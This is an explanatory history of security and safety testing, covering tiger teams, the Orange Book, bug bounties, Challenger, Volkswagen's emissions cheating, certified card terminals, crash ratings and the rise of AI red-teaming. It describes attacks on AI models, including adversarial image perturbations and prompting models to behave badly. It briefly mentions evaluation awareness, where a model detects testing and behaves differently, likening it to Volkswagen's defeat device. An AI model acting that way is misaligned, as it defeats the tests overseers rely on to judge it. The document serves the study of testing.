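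Schell wanted to make the part of the operating system that enforced security small enough to check completely. This security kernel would sit between the hardware and the rest of the operating system and approve or refuse every request for data. If it worked, mistakes elsewhere could not reveal secrets. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions. Schell hoped to raise evaluation above "a mere game of wits with an attacker", because evaluators would only have to verify that the kernel followed a mathematical model of security, rather than imagine every attack.

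David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, developed the most influential model between 1972 and 1976. It gives every user, program and file a level L, from unclassified up to top secret, and has two main rules:

- A program p may read a file f only if L(p) ≥ L(f), so nobody can read above their clearance.
- A program that can read f may write to a file g only if L(g) ≥ L(f), so nothing secret can end up in a less secret file.

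The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does its visible job while secretly copying data for someone else. Bell and LaPadula then argued by induction that a system will always be secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted step leads from one secure state to another. Evaluators can therefore check each kind of step without checking every possible sequence.

Real computers did not fit the model neatly. A program that prints everyone's documents has to handle all levels at once, which breaks the second rule, so engineers had to exempt it and prove separately that it could be trusted. Programs could also pass information without opening a forbidden file, for example by varying when they used a shared processor. Designers could slow such "covert channels", but closing them all would have made the system too slow for legitimate users. In 1976 theorists showed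 that no general procedure could certify every possible protection system.

In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by reclassifying everything at the lowest level of secrecy. McLean argued that this system would count as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem, although anyone could read everything in it. Specialists disagreed about whether the example refuted the model, but it does show that a proof can establish only that a system meets a definition. People still have to judge whether the definition matches what they mean by security, much as they must judge whether a test resembles real use.

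### The Orange Book

The Defense Department used these ideas to write a grading scheme for commercial products, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. Everyone called it the Orange Book, after its cover. The department published it in August 1983 and reissued it as a military standard in December 1985, according to Jelen, in *A Stab at A2 Criteria*. The lowest grade, D, meant minimal protection or none. Lipner's history gives the number of evaluations completed at each of the others:

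| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The system also records who did what | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | The makers state a formal model of security | 6 |
| B3 | They argue convincingly that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | They show this with the help of an approved proof program | 4 |

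These figures include repeat evaluations of the same products, so even fewer separate products reached the top.

Government officials had fought over who should do the grading. In 1980 Stephen Walker, a Pentagon official, proposed a centre at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, pounded the desk and threatened to go to the President. The NSA got the centre, although Walker won the centre some independence from the agency's secretive code-makers. The centre became the National Computer Security Center, which had teams of experts compare products with the criteria and kept a list of those they had evaluated.

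Company engineers who had helped to shape the criteria expected to understand them, but the evaluators often read the criteria differently. The two sides argued over what counted as an object that needed protection and how much paperwork an ordinary product required. A participant in a 1988 online discussion defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Lipner is a well-informed witness because he had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, but he is not neutral, since he worked for a computer maker. The evaluators had to apply short, general rules consistently to products that worked in very different ways.

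The highest class, A1, required a proof about the design but not about the finished program. Officials had hoped to add a class A2 for proofs about the program, but the work was too slow. On one successful project, a trained specialist could verify about two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one person would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years to verify the 10,000 lines in the kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. The country had perhaps 200 such specialists.

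Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the best-known proof programs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof". They thought nobody should trust a program until someone had shown that it matched its proven design. Peter Neumann, a former colleague, answered that a perfect proof about the code would be irrelevant if the design was wrong, and that companies changed their products faster than anyone could prove things about them. Neumann valued proof mainly as a way to find flaws, which tiger teams were also good at.

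A1 products sold badly. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. Its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating instead of B3 would add at most 5 per cent to the market for a new version. Digital Equipment built a secure system for its VAX computers, but by the time customers could try it in 1989, the hardware was ageing and many users had moved from shared machines to workstations. Lipner, then a manager at Digital, cancelled it.

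MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and out of date when they arrived. Government buyers who had asked for strong security then waived the requirement and bought something cheaper, leaving fewer customers to share the cost. Export controls, which existed partly because officials feared that secure computers abroad would make American spying harder, shrank the market further. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to data than about keeping it secret, and had no use for military secrecy levels.

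In the late 1980s the government settled for a lower security target and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies complied, and many of the features C2 required are now ordinary. The National Research Council judged in *Computers at Risk* (1991) that the Orange Book could be only an interim stage. In the late 1990s independent researchers began publicising flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that certified products fared no better under attack than the others.

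### Hackers become professionals

Many of those researchers had been hackers. In the 1980s, hackers traded tips on electronic bulletin boards and competed to control other people's computers. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Wearing Many Hats*, use dozens of interviews and archives to show how some of these hackers became respected experts during the 1990s.

Hackers needed a place where engineers would take them seriously. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could describe a security flaw. An official response team at Carnegie Mellon University already sent warnings, but these were often vague, and Bugtraq's early readers wanted the details. In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman found that people at NASA and defence contractors wrote to the list alongside hackers with addresses such as crimelab.com.

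The list was a centre of the "full disclosure" movement, whose members believed in publishing security flaws. They argued that criminals often knew about the flaws already, and that administrators needed the same knowledge to defend their systems. Opponents thought that publication helped attackers and amounted to extorting repairs from companies. Both sides had a point, since the description that helps an administrator fix a flaw can also help a criminal find it.

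Companies often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical". The L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, responded with the motto "make the theoretical practical", and they and others wrote programs that demonstrated the flaws. In 1997 Jeremy Allison released one that exposed a weakness in how Microsoft's Windows NT protected passwords. Microsoft answered that this was not a security flaw but a reminder to guard administrators' accounts, so even a working attack did not settle what counted as a flaw.

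That summer, Microsoft employees took three of their hacker critics to dinner in Las Vegas. One called it a good first effort, and another nearly walked out. In 2002, after years of bad publicity, Bill Gates declared security the company's "highest priority", and Microsoft began hiring hackers. A member of the L0pht described the policy as hiring the people Microsoft couldn't beat.

Like the AIDS activists in Epstein's study, the hackers had knowledge that insiders needed and learned to present themselves as responsible colleagues. Their leverage came from being able to publish what they found, whereas patients could refuse to join a trial. The hackers also benefited from good timing. Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes how the internet boom and fears of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" raised demand for security experts, and how some hackers advised the government after the attacks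 of September 2001.

Hackers and companies gradually settled on a compromise called "coordinated disclosure", in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company first and publishes once it is fixed, or if the company neglects it. An "anti-security" movement rejected the compromise and wanted to keep flaws within the underground. Some of its members broke into the computers of hackers who had turned professional. Other critics asked whose security the new profession served, since companies were also selling hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

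Employers had doubts as well. In a discussion of tiger teams, Powell (1994), writing from an address at the computer maker Sun, pointed out that someone who can break into a machine may not know how to secure it. Powell would pay only testers who could be trusted to reveal everything they found. A Bugtraq contributor said some sites checked this by planting holes before the tiger team arrived. If the team found only half of them, the sites doubted the team's methods or honesty.

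Planted holes can also help estimate how many real ones a team has missed. If the team finds 10 of 20 planted holes and 15 that nobody planted, it has probably found about half of the real ones too, so about 15 remain. This works only if the planted holes are as hard to find as the real ones. The owner has to judge whether they are, and a clever attacker may look for a kind of hole that the owner never thought to plant.

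### Paying by the bug

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* mentions an early example from 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. The offer advertised the product as much as it tested it. In 1995, Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security flaws in a trial version of its web browser. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs* reports that Netscape's top prize of $500 remained roughly standard until 2010, when Google offered $1,337 and Mozilla soon responded with $3,000.

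By then, hackers were openly asking to be paid for finding flaws. In March 2009, three well-known researchers announced a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". *Hugs Not Bugs* (Sutton, 2009) reports the objection that researchers have a moral duty to disclose flaws for free, for the benefit of everyone who uses the software. Miller (2009), one of the three, replied that more people would look for flaws and report them if they were paid.

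Security companies were already buying flaws from researchers and reporting them to software makers. Krebs on Security (2010) counted about 175 flaws that Microsoft repaired in 2009. Two of these buying programmes had reported 62 of them, more than a third. This supports Miller, though some of the researchers might have reported the flaws anyway.

A few large intermediaries, such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, now organise much of this work (Plantin and Hurel, 2025, *The platformization of cybersecurity*). *Bounty Everything*, by Ellis and Stevens, compares bug hunting to piecework. Hunters receive nothing for searches that find no bugs, and each company decides which bugs deserve payment. Ellis and Stevens warn that badly designed programmes may let companies keep releasing unfinished software and leave workers in insecure jobs to find the faults. Paying for bugs had nevertheless become so ordinary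 that Facebook and Twitter tried extending the idea to social harms, according to SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University.

### What "red team" means now

A military red team may attack an assumption, and it succeeds if commanders notice something they had overlooked. A security red team attacks a working organisation, including its buildings, staff and computers. In 2000 the red team at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described asking executives about their "worst nightmares" and then playing a particular type of enemy, such as a terrorist who is afraid of getting caught. The team preferred to start during a system's design (Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses*).

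For AI, the term usually covers something narrower. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. In most exercises, organisers gave a group of people access to a finished model and asked them to make it behave badly, usually by typing prompts. An "attack" might be an attempt to break the law or just an unusual question. Singh and colleagues want testers to examine the company that built the model and the society that will use it, and Majumdar and colleagues argue much the same. Members of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance worked on both reports, so the two are not independent.

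AI developers adopted the vocabulary of attack and the idea of authorising people to attack one's own system. They less often adopted the practices of studying a particular enemy and starting tests early. They also lack the fairly clear sign of success that security testers have. A security tester who reads a forbidden file has broken in, but whether a chatbot's answer is harmful can depend on who is reading it and why. Microsoft's dispute with Allison shows that computer security has unclear cases too, but AI testers meet them much more often.

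### Does its spread show that it works?

One argument for attack-based testing is that it keeps finding real faults that a system's makers missed. It can also persuade people who would ignore a written warning, as Microsoft's critics discovered. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that developers of the Boeing 777, who had strong reasons to want real protection, used tiger teams to check the barriers between processes in its flight-control software. The developers did not rely on attack alone, and an airliner must pass many other tests.

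The Anderson panel had seen tiger teams break in every time and concluded that owners needed a different method. Attacking systems still became the accepted test, partly because proving them secure was slow and hard to sell. A company can hire a team for a few weeks without redesigning its product, and a bounty costs little until somebody finds a flaw. The hackers' publicity and the fears that followed the September 2001 terrorist attacks also helped, but neither is evidence that the tested systems became safer.

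Nearly thirty years after the panel reported, Sandia's red team broke into, or devised a successful mock attack on, all 35 systems it examined over two years. The systems belonged to customers who had asked for the test, so they were not a random sample. If they had been, the result would put the team's true success rate above about 92 per cent (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05). Because every system failed, the pass-or-fail results could not show which was safest. Sandia's staff also recorded how long each defence lasted and found that the stronger ones held out only minutes longer. The record does not prove that earlier testing was useless, because attackers had improved and computers had joined networks since 1972.

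Better evidence would show whether finding and repairing flaws hinders real attackers. A study of the Chromium and Firefox bounty programmes estimated the chance that someone else would rediscover a reported flaw, and concluded that discovery and repair did make flaws harder for attackers to find. But the flaws outside hunters reported differed significantly from those the companies' own staff found and from those attackers used. Using both kinds of tester therefore uncovers more flaws than relying on one, but together they may still miss flaws that attackers use.

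## What happens to a safety test once it is routine or required?

One company may set up a bug bounty because it wants to find its flaws, and another because customers ask for one or competitors already have one. The two programmes look the same from outside, but one that exists to satisfy customers can last for years even if nobody fixes the reported flaws. When a practice becomes expected, routine or required, sociologists call the process "institutionalisation". A routine test has staff, a budget and written rules, so it no longer depends on a few determined reformers. It may also continue after it has stopped finding much.

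### Why organisations adopt the same practices

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and large customers. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government money and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure leads managers to copy an organisation that seems successful when they cannot tell what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in training and take them from job to job.

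In the lecture *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologist Walter Powell (2023) later added that the three pressures matter where competition based on performance is weak. Where it is fierce, he argues, organisations grow alike because those that differ fail. Such competition is often weak in safety testing, because a carmaker learns within months whether a new model sells but may wait years to learn how well it protects people. Powell also lists faults in the 1983 paper, including that it does not explain how practices die out or what happens when the pressures conflict.

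Any of the three pressures can spread a practice that doesn't work. A company that copies a good test may get a good test, or it may copy only the visible parts and leave out what made them useful.

### When the procedure and the work drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many procedures because doing so makes them look responsible, which brings them support and protects them from charges of negligence. The procedures often fit the work badly. Organisations cope by "decoupling", keeping the official procedure while staff work in whatever way they find practical. Managers then avoid inspections that would expose the gap and prefer measures that cannot embarrass anyone. A hospital, for example, may count the patients it treats rather than those it cures.

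Decoupled organisations still function because people assume their colleagues are competent and honest. Meyer and Rowan call this the "logic of confidence" and do not regard it as fraud. It may even be the best way to get good work from people whose rules don't suit their task. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with schools. They expected less among carmakers, because customers and governments can inspect a car. But a buyer cannot see how a car's frame will bend in a crash and has to rely on a test.

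The accounting scholar Michael Power studied inspection in the 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors cannot watch all of an organisation's work, so they check its records and controls, and the organisation changes its work to produce things that auditors can check. Power's university submitted a case study to REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, to show that Power's research had made a measurable difference. According to the case study, value-for-money audits were meant to find out whether policies worked but tended to measure outputs and costs.

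In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms of *The Audit Society*: that it concentrated on Britain, did not explain what keeps the process going, and selected cases in which auditing had already taken over. The last criticism also applies to any list of testing scandals, because a list of failures cannot show how often routine tests fail.

### Challenger

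On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and each joint between cases was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how, over the next nine years of tests and flights, engineers and managers repeatedly reinterpreted departures from the design as acceptable. She calls this the "normalisation of deviance". In each round, they noticed a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew and came back. In the next round, they compared any new damage with the damage they had last accepted, rather than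 with the original design, which allowed none.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the early decisions by NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters:

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | In a test with pressurised water, the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close | Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of the gap |
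| 1977–79 | Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre called the design "unacceptable" and warned of a catastrophic gas leak | Investigators found no reply to the engineers' memos; NASA later used larger rings and thicker metal spacers but kept the design |
| May 1980 | A NASA committee asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including firings at 40 to 90°F | NASA answered that existing and planned tests were enough |
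| November 1980 | NASA did not know whether the backup ring would seal once pressure passed about 40% of the maximum | NASA still classified the joint as having a backup |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a main ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | New tests convinced Marshall's managers that the backup could not be relied on | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup and went on flying |

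More rings came back damaged in 1984 and 1985. Experiments suggested that a ring could still seal after losing about three times as much rubber as it had lost in flight, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected that engineers give a bridge a safety factor so that it can carry extra weight without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. In the summer of 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for each flight.

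Vaughan explains why these decisions seemed reasonable at the time. The shuttle had faults on every mission, so one more did not stand out. The evidence was mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Some warnings seemed weak because they arose in conditions nobody expected to recur, such as a rare Florida freeze. Others became so frequent that staff took them as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

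NASA held a demanding review before every launch that was open to all and meant to be adversarial. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so the review confirmed what those engineers had already accepted. Congress expected launches to keep to schedule, and NASA halted flights for obvious dangers but not to study an ambiguous one at length. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were supposed to check, and could not run their own tests. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence, except that people at NASA followed the rules closely and felt safer for having done so.

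### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January was far colder than for any earlier launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Marshall's managers challenged the advice in a teleconference, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion, although their engineers still objected. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

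According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. But they had more data than they used. Engineers had inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had heat damage to the booster O-rings, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be C(19,3)/C(23,7), or about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 63°F cutoff was chosen after the fact. The discussion the night before the launch concentrated on flights with damage, one of which had launched at 75°F, and the pattern was hard to see without the undamaged flights.

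The Commission put more of the blame on managers than Vaughan does. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The memos from the 1970s support this. NASA's own engineers had rejected the design in writing, so the damage cannot have seemed normal to everyone. Vaughan replies that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history, and that both engineers and managers had judged it safe to fly.

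Vaughan also points out that replacing people did not fix the problem. The responsible managers moved to other jobs or retired early, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept it. The official report on Columbia drew the same parallel, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that does so, so it is not independent support. The two explanations are compatible, because an organisation's habits can make bad news easy to discount and a manager can still be at fault for not passing it on.

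### Volkswagen

The people who reviewed Challenger's joints mostly believed their verdict. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, knew that their diesel cars exceeded American limits on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, and they designed the cars to pass the test anyway.

American regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published timetable of speeds. The timetable made the test reproducible, but it also meant that manufacturers knew exactly what a car would have to do. Volkswagen's software detected a test from the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car on rollers, for example, can cover miles without anyone turning the wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back at other times. AI researchers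 worry about a similar problem, evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The group hoped to show that diesels built for America's strict limits were cleaner than those sold in Europe. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them around California, and they drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. The American limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

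| Car | Emissions on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times as high |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times as high |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit on most routes |

The Jetta emitted about 1.5 grams per kilometre, 35 times the limit. But both Volkswagens met the standard on rollers in a Californian government laboratory. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the equipment or to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in ordinary driving.

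Volkswagen blamed the university's results, published in May 2014, on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that nearly half a million cars in the United States had the deceptive software and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. In 2016 it agreed to an American settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties.

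In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had settled charges of using the same trick, building engines that ran cleaner in the official test than on the highway. As part of that settlement, engineers at West Virginia University had developed portable equipment for checking trucks. But regulators still relied on laboratory tests to approve new cars.

Since 2017, new car models in Europe have also had to pass a test on the road. At first, the rules let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. Regulators allowed this partly because portable equipment is less precise and traffic varies. A road test reflects normal driving better than a test on rollers, but its results are harder to reproduce.

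### Certified card terminals

Shoppers who type a PIN into a card terminal depend on a security test they will probably never see. US government experts evaluated products under the Orange Book. Under Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced it, the manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, point out that manufacturers will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

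The scheme has two safeguards. A government body reads the laboratory's report before deciding whether to issue the certificate, and it can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and strict laboratories complained that they were losing business.

The standard for card terminals required them to resist the insertion of a device that records PINs. Ingenico advertised its i3300 terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. A compartment at the back had room to hide the recording device. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before researchers published this one.

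When Murdoch and colleagues asked how the terminal had passed, they could not find out which laboratory had tested it and were refused the report. They later learned that no government certification body had been involved. The British banks' trade association ran its own version of the scheme and called the terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would notice. This version kept the name and the laboratory test but dropped government certification, the step meant to keep laboratories honest. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan mean by decoupling. Nobody outside the scheme could examine the laboratory's work, so there is no proof that it passed the terminal to please a customer.

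A strict evaluation can also fail if it covers the wrong part of a product. The IBM 4758, a computer card in which banks kept secret keys, earned the highest rating under an American standard for its hardware and core software. Its defences included layers of wire mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays. But the evaluation left out the program that decided which keys could leave the card. That program would release a key only if it was encrypted with another key, a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves.

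The card could also make keys of an older, 56-bit type, which it treated as 112-bit keys with two identical halves. An attacker could have it make two of these and then find each by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. The program did not check that the halves of a key belonged together, so the attacker could join half of one key to half of the other. The card accepted the result as a full 112-bit key, although finding it had taken at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses rather than 2¹¹². The attacker could then have the card lock its other keys with this one and, knowing it, could unlock them all.

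Weak certification harms people who had no part in choosing it. When customers dispute a withdrawal, banks sometimes argue in court that the system is certified, so the customer must have been careless or dishonest. Many of the banks' own certification schemes withhold the reports that a customer's expert would need to challenge this argument. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to use commercial laboratories. Government evaluation also had failures. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panelist as saying that people thought an Orange Book rating of C2 meant something, "but it didn't".

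### Crash ratings

Consumer crash ratings are a more successful routine test. In 1978 the American road safety agency, NHTSA, began crashing new cars into a barrier and publishing the results, so that buyers could compare models. Cars already had to meet legal minimums, but the published results gave manufacturers a reason to exceed them.

In the 1990s a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, found several weaknesses in these ratings. The agency crashed only one car of each model because of the cost, so nobody knew how much a score might change in a repeat test. Buyers could compare only cars of similar weight, although a heavier car generally protects its occupants better. The committee doubted that test scores would ever closely match road deaths, which also depend on who drives a car, where and how much. It still expected improved ratings to save lives, because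 manufacturers would design cars to score well.

Evidence from real crashes supports this. In 1994 NHTSA studied head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, where one car had scored well in crash tests and the other badly. Drivers wearing seat belts in the better-scoring car were about 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die. Both drivers were in the same collision, so differences in roads or speed limits cannot explain the result.

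The insurers' research institute, IIHS, started its own crash-test ratings in 1995. It crashed cars at 40 mph with 40 per cent of the front hitting the barrier, which puts more strain on one side of the frame. Few models earned the top rating of "good" at first, but within about fifteen years nearly all did. The institute later found that drivers of cars rated good were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Safer drivers may choose safer cars, and newer cars also improve in other ways, so the rating probably does not explain the whole difference.

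Manufacturers also designed cars to do well on the test. In 2012 the institute added a crash in which only a quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models it tested, just two earned a good rating. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many soon did well. The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. Some manufacturers had reinforced the side the institute tested and neglected the other.

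Power's argument predicts this behaviour, but it differs from Volkswagen's because the stronger driver's side protected drivers on the road, whereas Volkswagen's pollution controls worked fully only in the test. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017. In 2022 it put a dummy in the back seat for its older frontal test, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs earned a good rating. Designing to the test can therefore do a lot of good if the test is realistic and somebody keeps looking for what it leaves out, but it can also do harm, as it did with the early airbags.

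### Who pays, who sees and what follows

Insurers pay for the IIHS tests and save money when fewer people are hurt, whereas terminal makers paid the laboratories that judged them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence that it matters who pays the tester. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories to be assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and their work was subject to spot checks. They were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of this was due to payment alone.

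The Volkswagen fraud happened even though the government laboratory was independently funded and had no stake in the company. Payment by the manufacturer also doesn't always ruin a test. Aircraft makers pay the engineers who certify their aircraft, but a crash is hard to hide, and airlines can buy from someone else. Payment by the manufacturer seems to do the most harm when outsiders have no other way to judge a product.

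It therefore matters who can see the results. The West Virginia engineers published their figures, and Californian regulators could repeat the measurements. Anyone can look up a car's crash rating. But the customers whose banks accused them of carelessness could not read the reports on the terminals, and the officials who launched Challenger had not heard what Thiokol's engineers thought.

Changing a test makes it harder to design for, but also makes results from different years harder to compare. One compromise is to keep the standard test and add others that manufacturers cannot predict. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers it might test any car under other conditions found in normal driving.

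Failing a test must also have consequences. A poor crash rating can reduce sales, and Volkswagen confessed when regulators threatened to keep its new diesels off the market. By contrast, as far as Murdoch and colleagues knew, no laboratory had lost its licence over a weak evaluation, and NASA could waive its own launch restrictions. But a heavy penalty gives people more reason to hide a failure. If a bad result would ground a fleet or halt sales, someone other than the people who produce it should be able to check it.

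## How did red-teaming become a standard safety practice for AI?

AI developers began red-teaming their own models before any law required it, whereas governments wrote the emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on. The developers took the term "red-teaming" from computer security, and its meaning widened as other groups began using it.

### Breaking in and behaving badly

Security engineers were the first to red-team AI. Since 2013, researchers have known that changes too small for a person to notice can make a program that recognises pictures go wrong. In a common version of the attack, the attacker starts with a picture x that the program labels correctly, then searches for a change δ that alters no pixel by more than a tiny amount ε but makes the program label x + δ as something else. Engineers can easily agree on whether such an attack worked, because the label either changes or stays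 the same.

In October 2020, Microsoft and the research contractor MITRE, with 11 other organisations, released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, now called ATLAS. It draws on real attacks and red-team demonstrations, and gave engineers a shared list of what an intruder might try. Singh and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI red-teaming did not begin with chatbots.

AI safety researchers were concerned with a different fault: a language model can produce racist abuse or dangerous advice without anyone breaking into a system. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that would provoke bad answers from another. The same year Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", as Gillespie and colleagues recount. Both teams put "red teaming" in the titles of their papers. Their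 methods let them collect bad answers in bulk, which they could use to train and test later models.

### Red teams become part of a launch

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could type anything into a powerful model. Users posted strange and harmful answers online, and in February 2023 a New York Times columnist described being "deeply unsettled" by a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Meanwhile, companies were setting up internal teams to find such answers. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI enlisted more than 50 outside experts to test it. Most came from cybersecurity or "trust and safety", the departments that decide what users may post online. In its report on the model, OpenAI conceded that people now used "red-teaming" for work that might better be called "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing".

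Red-teaming was familiar work for content moderation staff, but it took place at an earlier stage. They had spent years deciding which posts to remove, and now had to decide which answers a model should refuse to give. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the categories are strikingly similar, including graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Moderators' experience was useful again, but the companies could also repeat the early mistakes of social media platforms. The platforms had first relied on their own engineers, who often underestimated the harm done to women and minorities.

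Red-teaming gave companies something to show customers and investors. OpenAI featured its red-teaming prominently when it announced its video generator Sora in early 2024, and a short film about Google's red team had more than a million views by 2025. Companies also had financial reasons to find faults. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its customer service chatbot. Smaller companies could hire new firms that sold red-teaming as a service.

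In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini was drawing Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. This happened because Google had been adding hidden diversity terms to users' requests so that a request for a picture of chief executives, for example, would not produce only white men. In the argument that followed, some people thought a model should not repeat historical bias, while others thought that removing the bias was "woke" or falsified history. A red team at Google could have found the problem beforehand, but it could not have settled that dispute.

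### What governments asked for

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the definition, dedicated teams usually do this testing with adversarial methods, often in collaboration with the developer. The flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and possible misuse, so the definition covered concerns of security engineers, safety researchers and moderators.

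The order required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their red-team tests with the government. This was narrower than the requirement to red-team that Singh and colleagues describe, since a company that tested little would have had little to report. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for the tests.

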